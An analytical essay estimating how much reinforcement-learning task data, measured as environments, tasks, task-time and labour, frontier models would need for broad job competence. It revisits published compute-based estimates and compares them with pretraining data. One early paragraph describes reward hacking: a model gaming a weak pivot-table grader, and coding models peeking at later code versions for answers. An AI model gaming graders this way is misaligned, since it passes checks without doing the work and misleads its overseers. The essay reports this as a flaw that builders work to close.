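# How much task data and how many environments reinforcement learning would need for broad job competence

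## What is being counted, and in which units

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the program towards whatever scored well. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it as the second of two main training stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This gives it wide knowledge and fluent language but much less practice at doing things, because a web page usually contains the finished spreadsheet or program and leaves out the hours of work that produced it.

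RL on problems with checkable answers took off in 2024 with OpenAI's o1 model, which was trained this way on mathematics and code. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them, report that it has since spread to office work such as filing reports, updating customer records and handling spreadsheets. *RL environments and RL for science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and credits RL and other late-stage training with all of the models' gains over eighteen months.

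The text for pretraining was already on the internet, but someone has to make most of the tasks a model practices on in reinforcement learning. Estimates of how many tasks a model would need before it could do most of the jobs in an economy often count different things, so it helps to follow a single task through training before adding any up.

### One task, from instruction to update

In one of Barber and Denain's examples, a model working in a copy of Excel has to make a pivot table that totals a dataset's revenue by region. The copy of Excel is the environment, which determines what the model can do (select cells, open a menu, type a formula) and what happens when it does. The task is the instruction together with a grader, which here compares the finished table with a reference solution. Other graders run software tests or use a second language model to mark the work against a list of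 criteria.

The model now makes a complete attempt at the task, called a rollout. It opens the sheet, selects the data, inserts a table, chooses a column to group by, and stops. It repeats the same task many times, and the rollouts differ because a language model picks its words and actions partly at random. Suppose it makes eight rollouts, and two produce the right table. In three others the model counts the orders instead of adding up the revenue, and in the remaining three it misses the last rows of the data. The group size is eight and the pass rate is two in eight, or 25%.

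A widely used family of algorithms, of which the best known is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), learns by comparing the rollouts within such a group. If r₁ to rₙ are the scores of n rollouts, the simplest version gives rollout i an advantage of

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

A correct table scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training program then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. It then moves on to other tasks and may return to this one later.

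If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. As Barber and Denain point out, the task has then used computing time and taught the model nothing, but it is still included in any count of tasks.

The grader can also go wrong. If it checked only the grand total, a model could type the right number into an empty cell, skip the pivot table and get full marks, and training would then strengthen that habit. Developers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of a good task. In coding tasks, for example, models have found the answer by looking at later versions of the same code that the builder had left accessible. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that closing such gaps takes "many many iterations". So a task that an office worker finishes in 15 minutes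 may take its builder a day or more.

### Four quantities

The size of a training set can be measured by its number of environments, its number of tasks, its task-time or its expert labour. Task-time is how long a skilled human would need to do all the tasks once each. Expert labour is the time people spent building and checking the tasks. These four measures can differ by orders of magnitude for the same set.

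The word "environment" causes the most confusion. In the older RL literature, an environment defines how the simulated world responds to actions, how it gives reward, and which starting situations can occur, and a task is one of those starting situations. Today's developers and suppliers use the word more loosely. Barber and Denain report that some people mean a single software container with one task, while others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. The number of tasks per environment also varies with the kind of work. A coding environment commonly holds one task, because it takes fairly little work to set up a code repository as it was just before somebody fixed a particular bug. A convincing copy of Excel takes far more work, so its builders reuse it for many tasks, sometimes hundreds. Some forecasters avoid the ambiguity by counting every separately graded task as an environment.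 Others mean broad types, with all of coding as one environment and all of mathematics as another.

A hypothetical training set shows how much the counts can differ. It contains 20,000 coding environments with one task each and 100 office-software environments with 300 tasks each. In this example, a skilled person needs two hours to do an average task, and building and checking a task takes ten hours, including its share of the work on the environment. All the figures in the table are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from any source.

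| | Coding | Office software | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 20,000 | 100 | 20,100 |
| Tasks | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Task-time | 40,000 hours | 60,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Expert labour | 200,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 500,000 hours |

Going by environments, this is almost entirely a coding set. Going by tasks, most of it is office work.

Converting hours into years adds another ambiguity, because "years of experience" can mean continuous years or working years. A continuous year has 8,760 hours, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so one continuous year equals about 4.4 working years. The 100,000 hours of task-time in the table equal 11.4 continuous years or 50 working years. The 500,000 hours of labour equal 250 expert labour-years, where an expert labour-year is one working year spent building and checking tasks.

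The same problem arises in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, in which a thousand people in each job record their work for four months, yielding 300 years' worth of experience. These must be working years, because a thousand people employed for a third of a year add up to 333 years of employment. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is about 76 continuous years. Reading the 300 as continuous years would overstate the recorded hours roughly fourfold.

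The ten hours of building per task are the weakest number in the example. Barber and Denain give prices per task but no hours, and the true ratio of labour to task-time surely varies a great deal. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) describe a choice between putting a lot of engineering effort into a small number of hand-made tasks and writing a program that generates many more from templates, with less variety and a weaker training signal. They published the essay through a company that sells environments, so they have a commercial interest in the hand-made kind, though the trade-off itself is hard to dispute. A generated task can take almost no labour to build. Labour can also be less than task-time when the model has to rebuild a large piece of existing software. That might take a skilled engineer months, but the builder can test the copy against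 the original program and may need much less time.

A count of tasks is informative only to the extent that the tasks demand different things, and generated tasks may not. Ten thousand pivot-table tasks that differ only in their figures count as ten thousand by the definition above, but they may teach a model little more than the first few hundred did.

A rollout is one attempt by a model at a task, so rollouts have to be counted separately from tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said they wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At 64 rollouts per task, a single pass through the invented set of 50,000 tasks produces 3.2 million rollouts. The distinction matters for an objection Forethought sets out to answer, that automating the economy would take "millions of trajectories of every job". A trajectory is the record of one run through a piece of work, by a person or by a model.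 Recording a million runs by people would be an enormous undertaking for a single occupation, but a model could produce a million rollouts from about 16,000 tasks at 64 rollouts each.

### What "broad job competence" could mean

An estimate needs to define broad job competence as well as its units, starting with which jobs are included. Mechanize, the company that published Erdil and colleagues' essay, currently builds environments for software engineering, but says its long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the economy", which taken literally includes the work of electricians and nurses. Barber and Denain's examples of environments are a code repository and copies of Airbnb, a Bloomberg terminal and Excel, all of which exist entirely inside a computer. An estimate limited to jobs done at a screen can draw on environments like these, but an estimate for all work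 also has to account for physical skills, which a copy of a web application can't teach.

An estimate also has to specify what success rate it requires. A model that gets a task right half the time is useful to someone who checks its work, but it can't be left to do the job unsupervised. Errors also accumulate over long pieces of work. If a job needs ten steps in a row and a model performs each correctly 95% of the time, it completes all ten about 60% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and the model never corrects them. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Reaching the higher rate probably takes more tasks, especially rare and awkward ones. Training practice doesn't settle what success rate a job requires. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task once the pass rate reached around 70%, because the model has by then learned most of what the task can teach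 it, but this isn't evidence that 70% would satisfy an employer.

Success at tasks may not amount to success at the job. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu observed that models already beat most human engineers on narrow coding tasks but were far from replacing an engineer. Models have improved since then, but the distinction remains. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a writer at the research organisation Epoch AI suggests testing for competence at the job by giving the best available agents the tasks a person regularly does at work, and repeating the exercise as agents improve. The judgement is subjective and one person's job is a small sample, but the test can include parts of the job that nobody has turned into a graded exercise.

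The answer probably depends most on whether the model may keep learning after release. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a disagreement about a biologist's work, which includes recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on microscope slides. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that human workers are valuable because they learn such details on the job, without anyone having to build a training process for each one.

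If a model cannot learn a workplace's local details on the job, its developers have to supply them in advance, and the number of tasks grows with the number of workplaces as well as the number of occupations. If it can, the training set needs to cover only the knowledge and skills a competent newcomer has on the first day. Forethought expects future AI systems to discover learning methods that need no more examples of a job than a human does, in which case the millions of trajectories would no longer be necessary. Those methods do not yet exist, so an estimate of how many tasks today's methods would need can leave them out, as long as it says that it applies only to today's methods.

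### Why the question came up

In an online exchange in 2025, people who follow AI progress framed the question that later estimates try to answer. One side argued that much of the past progress forecasters attribute to better algorithms really came from better data. Developers pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and worked answers aimed at particular skills, and they commission detailed copies of websites and programs for models to practise in. This side compared the work to building the expert systems of the 1980s, for which engineers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. It argued that covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and very slow, and that developers' need for such work suggests their models lack something basic about how people learn.

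The claim about the past has some support, at least for pretraining. The experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared improvements in model design, from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, with improvements in training text, from a 2019 collection of roughly 9 billion tokens to a far larger and more carefully filtered one. The article's "naive interpretation" is that better data engineering accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Even if that reading is right, it concerns the selection of text that people had already written, so it can't be used to estimate how much new material RL would need.

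The other side of the exchange saw the same activity as a repeatable way to add skills. A company finds a valuable skill that its models lack, builds tasks for it, adds them to the next training run, and starts again with another skill. This cycle might eventually cover most jobs even if the models learn less efficiently than people do. It might also speed up, because models can help build the tasks and because training on some tasks improves performance on others, an effect known as transfer. The example given was that Claude had become better at playing Pokémon, apparently without any training on the game.

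Both accounts fit what developers were visibly doing. The person defending the second was unsure which was closer to the truth and wished that somebody would work out the numbers. What would it cost to train models for every major job the way they were being trained for mathematics and coding? How far would that cost fall as models helped make the tasks? How much does training already transfer to work that models have not practised, and does it transfer more widely as they become more capable and train on more varied material? The questions about transfer are the hardest to answer from outside, because the companies disclose little about what their models have trained on.

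## Estimating from training compute

Outsiders know more about how much compute AI companies use than about their training tasks, so the best-known estimate is based on compute. It calculates how much practice one model, whose RL training is partly public, got for the compute used, then scales the result up to the size of the largest training runs.

### The 10,000-year estimate

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) bases its estimate on DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to the paper, R1 practised on about 600,000 maths problems. If a person needs five minutes for each, that is 50,000 hours of task-time, or just under six continuous years. The paper estimates that the RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. Frontier developers were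 using around a thousand times as much for pretraining, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer who put that much computation into RL, and changed nothing else about how R1 learned, could use a thousand times as much task-time, or roughly 6,000 years.

The three authors round this up to 10,000 years and claim only that the order of magnitude is probably right. Mechanize, which sells RL environments, published both this essay and their essay on cheap tasks.

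For scale, they cite Windows Server 2008 and the video game GTA V, which they say each took roughly 10,000 years of human effort. Those are presumably years of employment, while the 6,000 years are continuous time, equal to about 26,000 working years. If so, the training set would contain as much work as two or three such projects.

### The same sum as a formula

Let C be the total FLOP of the RL stage, h the human hours per task, E the number of epochs (complete passes through the training set), G the group size, L the number of tokens in an average rollout, and F the FLOP spent on each token. Then

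task-time = (C × h) / (E × G × L × F)

The denominator is the computation used on one task over the whole run. The model attempts the task G times in each of E passes, and each attempt uses L × F. Dividing C by the denominator gives the number of tasks, and multiplying that number by h converts it to hours.

Barnett and colleagues changed C and held the other five terms fixed. They warn that future runs may use different epochs and group sizes, but the remaining three terms matter just as much. A model learning office work will probably be larger than R1, write much longer rollouts and practise on tasks that take a person more than five minutes.

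The figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP comes from an analysis that Ege Erdil, one of the three, wrote for Epoch AI soon after R1's release. DeepSeek's first paper left out two of the numbers he needed, so he took them from the company's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions per training step and 64 rollouts per question. He read about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout from the paper's graphs. Multiplying these numbers gives 524 million rollouts and about 2 trillion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and Erdil assumed 8 FLOP per weight, half for generating the token and half for learning from it. He said the two numbers from earlier work were his largest source of uncertainty.

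They also seem hard to reconcile with the 600,000 problems. At 1,024 problems a step, the model would have seen each one about 14 times over 8,000 steps. With 64 rollouts each time, it would have attempted every problem nearly 900 times.

### Checking the DeepSeek-R1 anchor

DeepSeek later published the missing numbers in a revised version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The numbers are for R1-Zero, the version of the model trained by RL alone, whose training run Erdil was estimating. The bottom row of the table is calculated by multiplication.

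| | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Group size | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts in the whole run | 524 million | 5.3 million |

So DeepSeek generated about a hundredth as many rollouts as Erdil assumed. At 4,000 tokens each, they would have taken roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, also about a hundredth of his figure. The true compute may be somewhat higher, because the rollouts grew longer after DeepSeek raised the length limit late in training.

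Chip time gives an independent check. R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put an H800's peak speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about 1.5 times that in 8-bit. Even if every chip had run constantly at its 8-bit peak, the total would have been about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, still below Erdil's estimate. In practice, chips run far below their peak during RL because generating text uses them inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of peak in one part of their article and 1% to 10% in another. At 1% to 20% of the 16-bit peak, R1-Zero used between 4 × 10²¹ and 7 × 10²² FLOP. The figure from the rollout count is near the bottom of that range.

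The figure of 600,000 problems also fails the check. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems for RL: 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. The training schedule implies 208,000 distinct questions, since 10,400 steps at 32 questions a step use 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 epochs. That is 2.6 times the number listed, but both figures are well below 600,000.

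DeepSeek uses the number 600,000 for worked solutions, not RL problems. After a first round of RL, its researchers had the model write several solutions to each of a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They then trained a model to imitate these solutions, a procedure called supervised fine-tuning. Erdil's own analysis for Epoch AI describes the 600,000 in this way, so the later essay probably counts worked solutions as RL problems by mistake. Only about 395,000 of the solutions were in maths, and several could come from the same problem.

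We can now redo the calculation with the same five minutes per problem and the same target of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All the results are illustrative.

| Problems in the anchor | Compute in the anchor | Task-time at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 5,700 continuous years |
| 80,000 to 208,000 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 760 to 2,000 |
| 80,000 to 208,000 | 7 × 10²² FLOP | about 6,500 to 17,000 |
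| 80,000 to 208,000 | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 76,000 to 200,000 |

Correcting only the number of problems lowers the estimate. Correcting the compute as well raises it by more than that. The published estimate of 10,000 years is near the bottom of the corrected range because the two large errors partly cancelled out.

The five-minute figure is a guess too, and the estimate is proportional to it. R1's maths problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads. Entrants in the AIME, an American contest often used to test models, get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, and olympiad problems take far longer. A multiple-choice chemistry question may take a specialist one minute.

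Scaling up from a different training run gives a very different answer. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* describes the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model. It ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is at most 5,760 problems, or 20 days of task-time at five minutes each. Scaling the task-time in proportion to compute gives about 820,000 years at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Phi-4-reasoning is a poor guide to a frontier model, since it has only 14 billion weights and had already learned from solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. But R1 isn't obviously a good guide either. Scaling up from any past run assumes that future runs will use the same model size and number of rollouts per problem, which they probably won't.

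### Varying the terms

Filling in the formula with values that suit a more recent training run is safer than relying on the anchor. In an illustrative central case, the compute is still 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An average task takes a skilled person two hours, and the model goes through the set twice, making 64 rollouts per task on each pass. A rollout has 100,000 tokens, which Erdil and colleagues gave in August 2025 as typical of frontier RL tasks in their experience. The model uses 100 billion weights per token at 8 FLOP each, which is a guess because the leading American developers keep such numbers secret.

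These values give 59 million tasks totaling 117 million hours of task-time. That is about 13,400 continuous years, or 59,000 working years. The table changes one term at a time and holds the others at their central values.

| Term | Central value | Values tried | Task-time in continuous years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (C) | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 to 54,000 |
| Human hours per task (h) | 2 | 0.5 to 7 | 3,300 to 47,000 |
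| Epochs (E) | 2 | 5 to 1 | 5,400 to 27,000 |
| Group size (G) | 64 | 128 to 16 | 6,700 to 54,000 |
| Tokens per rollout (L) | 100,000 | 500,000 to 20,000 | 2,700 to 67,000 |
| FLOP per token (F) | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹¹ | 4,500 to 36,000 |

Most of these ranges have some basis. The group size of 16 is DeepSeek's, and 128 is the larger of the two figures Barber and Denain heard from developers. Erdil and colleagues report an average of 20,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified, an older test made from real software bugs, and get to 500,000 by extending a trend of fivefold growth a year. They also assume a developer uses each task about five times across experiments and the final run. On the AI Alignment Forum, the commenter jsd quotes and agrees with a guess that a hard software task might need 100 to 1,000 rollouts in all. The central case has 128, and at 1,000 the task-time would fall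 to 1,700 years.

C is hard to estimate because developers rarely publish it. In 2025, Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with the largest total training budgets by about 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every few months, and then to slow to the general growth rate of about fourfold a year. The upper value in the table assumes one year of growth at that fourfold rate. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* still described the public data on RL scaling as thin, and estimated that RL was a small fraction of total training cost for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

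A company's total spending on computing would be a bad substitute for C. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. Much of the rest went on experiments, which can reuse the same tasks.

Setting every term to its extreme at once would give a range from about 4 years to 20 million years. Neither end is very plausible, because some of the terms move together. A task that takes a person longer usually takes the model more tokens, and if h and L both double, the task-time stays the same. The formula therefore depends on how many tokens the model uses per hour of human work. The central case uses 50,000, and Erdil's R1 figures give 48,000 if a person takes five minutes per problem. No one has shown that this ratio holds for bookkeeping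 or legal drafting, and the estimate would shift in proportion if it didn't.

What a developer would have to build depends on the length of the tasks as well as the total task-time. Six thousand continuous years are 52.6 million hours, or about 630 million five-minute problems or 7.5 million seven-hour tasks. The short problems might be algebra questions with a single final answer. In a seven-hour task, the model might have to reconcile a company's accounts, find out why two ledgers disagree and write up the correction. The developer would need a huge supply of questions with known answers for the short problems, and realistic files and a grader that can judge a day's work for the long tasks.

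The two collections also give the training program different amounts of feedback. If each rollout earns one score at the end, a pass through the short problems yields 84 times as many scores as a pass through the long tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts RL with pretraining, in which a model can learn from every token. In RL, a model may generate thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives any signal of success or failure.

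### Cotra's horizon lengths

The delay before feedback was already central to an earlier attempt to link data and computing. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train such a system. For the size of the model she used the human brain as a guide, and for the amount of training she used a rule that can be written as

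training compute = number of samples × horizon length × compute per subjective second

The number of samples grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of weights in the model. The horizon length is the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, it is about one subjective second, which is the amount of experience a model processes in place of one second of human thinking. For running a small business for a year, the horizon might be close to a year if decisions can be judged only from the year's accounts.

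Cotra didn't know which horizon length would matter, so she gave separate weights to short, medium and long cases, each covering a thousandfold range. Multiplying samples by horizon length gives an amount of experience, which we can compare with the task-time estimates above. The last column of the table uses 100 billion samples only as an illustration.

| Case | Horizon length, roughly | Middle of the range | Experience in 100 billion samples |
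|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 100,000 years |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 100 million years |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 100 billion years |

In the medium case, people could not feasibly supply every sample needed to teach a model tasks about as long as a working day. Since 2020, developers have become able to train models for such tasks without making every sample a long one. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, where it gets feedback on every token, and then practises longer tasks a comparatively small number of times.

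Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of rollouts RL needs. DeepSeek-R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before RL began. Even a low setting of Cotra's rule, with one sample for each of the 37 billion weights in use, would have required 37 billion rollouts. DeepSeek made 5.3 million, about 7,000 times fewer, and the share of AIME problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

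The saving may well be smaller for work the base model has hardly read about, or where results take months to arrive. R1's rollouts ended in an answer a program could check immediately, so they are weak evidence about managing people or running a laboratory. Cotra's question about the horizon remains open for such work, but multiplying every sample by a long horizon, as she did, no longer describes how developers train models.

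Later criticism of the report has often concerned its forecast of compute growth rather than its rule for how much experience a model needs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, describes a comparison with data from 2020 to 2025 showing that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That error changes the date of her forecast but doesn't affect the rule.

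### Absorbing data and needing it

Cotra's rule is meant to estimate how much training a capable system requires. The formula behind the 10,000 years only calculates how much task-time a budget allows, and has no term for what the model can do afterwards. A model could need far less or far more task-time than that to become competent at most jobs.

Reading the answer as a requirement leads to some odd results. If training budgets keep growing fourfold a year and the other terms stay the same, the central case rises from 13,400 years to 54,000 after one year and 214,000 after two, although no occupation has become harder to learn. Making the model more efficient can also raise the estimate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on a set of difficult maths problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. If training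 rollouts shrank by as much, the same budget would cover nearly nine times as many tasks, so the supposed requirement would rise.

The best reply comes from Erdil and colleagues, who argue that data and compute are complements, so a developer who spends heavily on one and skimps on the other wastes most of the money. In an enormous RL run on only a few thousand tasks, the model would soon solve all the tasks it could and learn nothing from further rollouts. So if companies are going to spend as much on RL as on pretraining anyway, the amount of data such a run can use is a fair guide to how much they will want to buy.

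This is convincing as a rough forecast of demand. But a developer short of tasks can instead run more rollouts on the hardest ones, let the model work longer on each, or put the money into pretraining. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that good problems might become hard to find, write or generate, in which case the supply of tasks would limit spending. And even if we knew exactly how much data companies will buy, we wouldn't know what the resulting model could do.

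Barnett and colleagues bridge that gap with an analogy to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. After pretraining on a large and varied body of text, GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, where earlier models had needed separate training for each. They expect RL across thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect. That is a reasonable bet, but nothing in the calculation supports it, and GPT-3's example is no more evidence for 10,000 years than for 1,000 or 100,000. Barnett and colleagues also doubt that their proposed training, in which models rebuild existing software, would lead to the full automation of labour. Such models might write complex programs from precise specifications and still be poor at management, or at planning outside software.

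*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, reports that RL on reasoning problems greatly improved reasoning but did little for benchmarks of user preference. Scores on those benchmarks rose more after DeepSeek added other kinds of data, including writing and general questions. If DeepSeek had used a thousand times as much compute on maths and coding problems alone, the formula would have given an estimate of thousands of years of practice, but the model might still have been a mediocre assistant.

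Estimating how much data is needed, rather than how much a training run could absorb, requires knowing how performance on real jobs rises with the quantity and variety of RL data. The nearest public evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's AIME score against RL compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose reading of the chart Epoch AI discusses, estimates that a hundredfold increase in compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. However, OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and the chart covers a single maths contest and doesn't show the number of tasks. Epoch AI also cites much smaller experiments in which a better training method more than doubled the slope of such a curve. Until someone measures a similar curve for work such as accounting or paralegal work, 10,000 years is best treated as a guess at how much practice material a large training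 run could use.

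## Comparing the result with pretraining data

Barnett and colleagues estimate that people writing at ordinary speeds would need tens of thousands of years to produce the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Measured in human time, a training set with 10,000 years of task-time would bring RL roughly to where pretraining stood in 2020. But comparisons by human time, computation and information give results that differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

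### Years of writing

An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words. One person typing without a break would need about 10,700 years at 40 words a minute, or 21,400 years at 20. In working years of 2,000 hours, the figures are about 47,000 and 94,000, so "tens of thousands" of years is fair by either measure.

The illustrative central case for RL, 13,400 continuous years of task-time, falls between the times needed to type GPT-3's training text at the two speeds. The match is partly luck, because typing time leaves out the thinking and research behind the text, while task-time includes all the work. At 500 words an hour, perhaps closer to the pace of writing a report, the text would take 51,000 years to write. One could also argue for using reading time, since the model reads the text and doesn't write it. A person reading 250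 words a minute would finish in about 1,700 years.

GPT-3 is also an old model to compare against. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, 120 times as many tokens as GPT-3. Typing that much at the same two speeds would take 1.3 to 2.6 million years without a break. The central case for RL would be at most 1% of that.

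Alibaba's researchers used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of Qwen3's training tokens, in the form of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. They don't give the share, but even if it was a third, the rest would still be 80 times the size of GPT-3's training data. These figures are rough, partly because the three-quarters rule fits English better than Chinese or computer code. Dwarkesh Patel says in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He gives no source, but Qwen3 is consistent with the low end of that range.

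Qwen3 is another example of how small an RL dataset can be compared with the pretraining text. Its reasoning stage of RL used only 3,995 problems with graders. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME maths contest rose from 70.1 to 85.1. At the AIME's 12 minutes per problem, the whole set would take about 800 hours.

That doesn't mean a month of practice is enough to learn an occupation, because the model already scored 70 before this stage, after training on worked solutions, and a later RL stage covered more than 20 other kinds of task. Its pretraining had also included a lot of synthetic maths. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines studied how much RL changes a model. It used a Llama model in some experiments because the synthetic maths in Qwen's pretraining makes it harder to tell what the model learned during RL. Still, the result from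 3,995 problems makes it hard to argue that RL has to match pretraining in human time before it is useful.

### Computation

The central case assumes the same compute budget as a frontier pretraining run, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The RL run would therefore use about 1,900 times as much compute as GPT-3's training, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per weight for each token.

By contrast, if DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, as its rollout count implies, it used about 0.2% as much computation as pretraining the base model.

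An RL run can use so much computation on comparatively little data because the model generates most of the tokens itself. In the central case, it generates 750 trillion tokens from 59 million tasks, about 20 times as many tokens as in Qwen3's pretraining data.

### Information

A score of pass or fail gives the training program at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It gives less when the result is predictable. If p is the pass rate, the average information in one score is

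H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, this is exactly one bit. For the pivot-table task, with two successes in eight attempts, it is 0.81 bits. At 2%, it is 0.14 bits, because a success provides 5.6 bits but happens only once in 50 attempts, and each of the 49 failures provides about 0.03 bits. At 99%, a score provides about 0.08 bits on average, which makes it harder to train a fairly reliable model to be very reliable.

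Pretraining has a target at every token. Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Common tokens are easier to guess, which lowers the figure to about 11 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can also use context to predict much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of training.

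Ord calculates that in RL, a model that writes 10,000 tokens before receiving a pass or fail gets less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. On an agentic task, where it might write a million tokens while operating software, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that the move to RL has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Thinking Machines makes a similar calculation and gets a factor of about 1,000 for rollouts of a few thousand tokens.

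The central case has 128 rollouts per task, or 7.5 billion in total, so its scores contain at most 7.5 billion bits, a little under a gigabyte. The table compares this with the two pretraining runs, using Ord's 3 bits per token. All the figures are illustrative calculations.

| | RL, central case | GPT-3 pretraining | Qwen3 pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time, continuous years | 13,400 | 10,700 to 21,400 | 1.3 to 2.6 million |
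| Computation, FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Information, bits | at most 7.5 billion | about 900 billion | about 108 trillion |

So the same RL run is about as large as GPT-3's pretraining when measured in human time, 1,900 times as large in computation, and less than a hundredth as large in bits of information. With everything else unchanged, the run would need 1.6 million years of task-time to match GPT-3's pretraining in bits, and nearly 200 million years to match Qwen3's.

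### Why a few bits can be enough

Ord warns against reading too much into the bit count, which by itself would imply that RL should hardly work. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and much of the information in text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Graders can also give partial credit, which raises the limit for RL, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each score.

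*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies directly to Ord and to Patel, who had made a similar argument. The essay notes that a model can also be trained to imitate successful rollouts token by token. Imitation gets a signal from every token, so by a count of bits it should easily beat RL, but the essay reports that it does worse in practice.

The proposed explanation is that most tokens in a rollout have little to do with whether it succeeds. In a correct pivot-table rollout, the model may have opened the menus in an unusual order or left a redundant note to itself. Imitation trains it to reproduce those details along with the one choice that mattered, which was to sum revenue rather than count orders. A pass-or-fail score contains much less information, but all of it concerns success. The essay is explicitly speculative and gives no measurements for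 the comparison with imitation. I would expect the size of the advantage to vary with the task, so it should not be used as a conversion rate between bits of text and bits of reward.

Thinking Machines has better evidence that useful changes can be small. Its researchers froze the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama model and used RL to train only an add-on with about 3 million weights. On school and competition maths, training the add-on worked as well as training all the model's weights. One of these runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the scores contained at most 320,000 bits. But the experiments covered only maths, and a model learning hundreds of occupations would presumably need to absorb more information.

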